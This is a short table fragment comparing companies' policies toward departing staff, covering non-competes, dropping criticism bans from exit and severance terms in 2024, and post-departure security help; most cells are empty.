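| Fixes flaws the leaver knew about | | | | | | |
| Delays a move to a rival | | | Non-competes for some UK staff (press; Google confirms selective use) | | | |
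| Leaves people free to criticise | Dropped the ban from standard exit papers (company, 2024) | Dropped the ban from standard severance terms (company, 2024) | | | | |
| Offers security help after departure | | | | | | |
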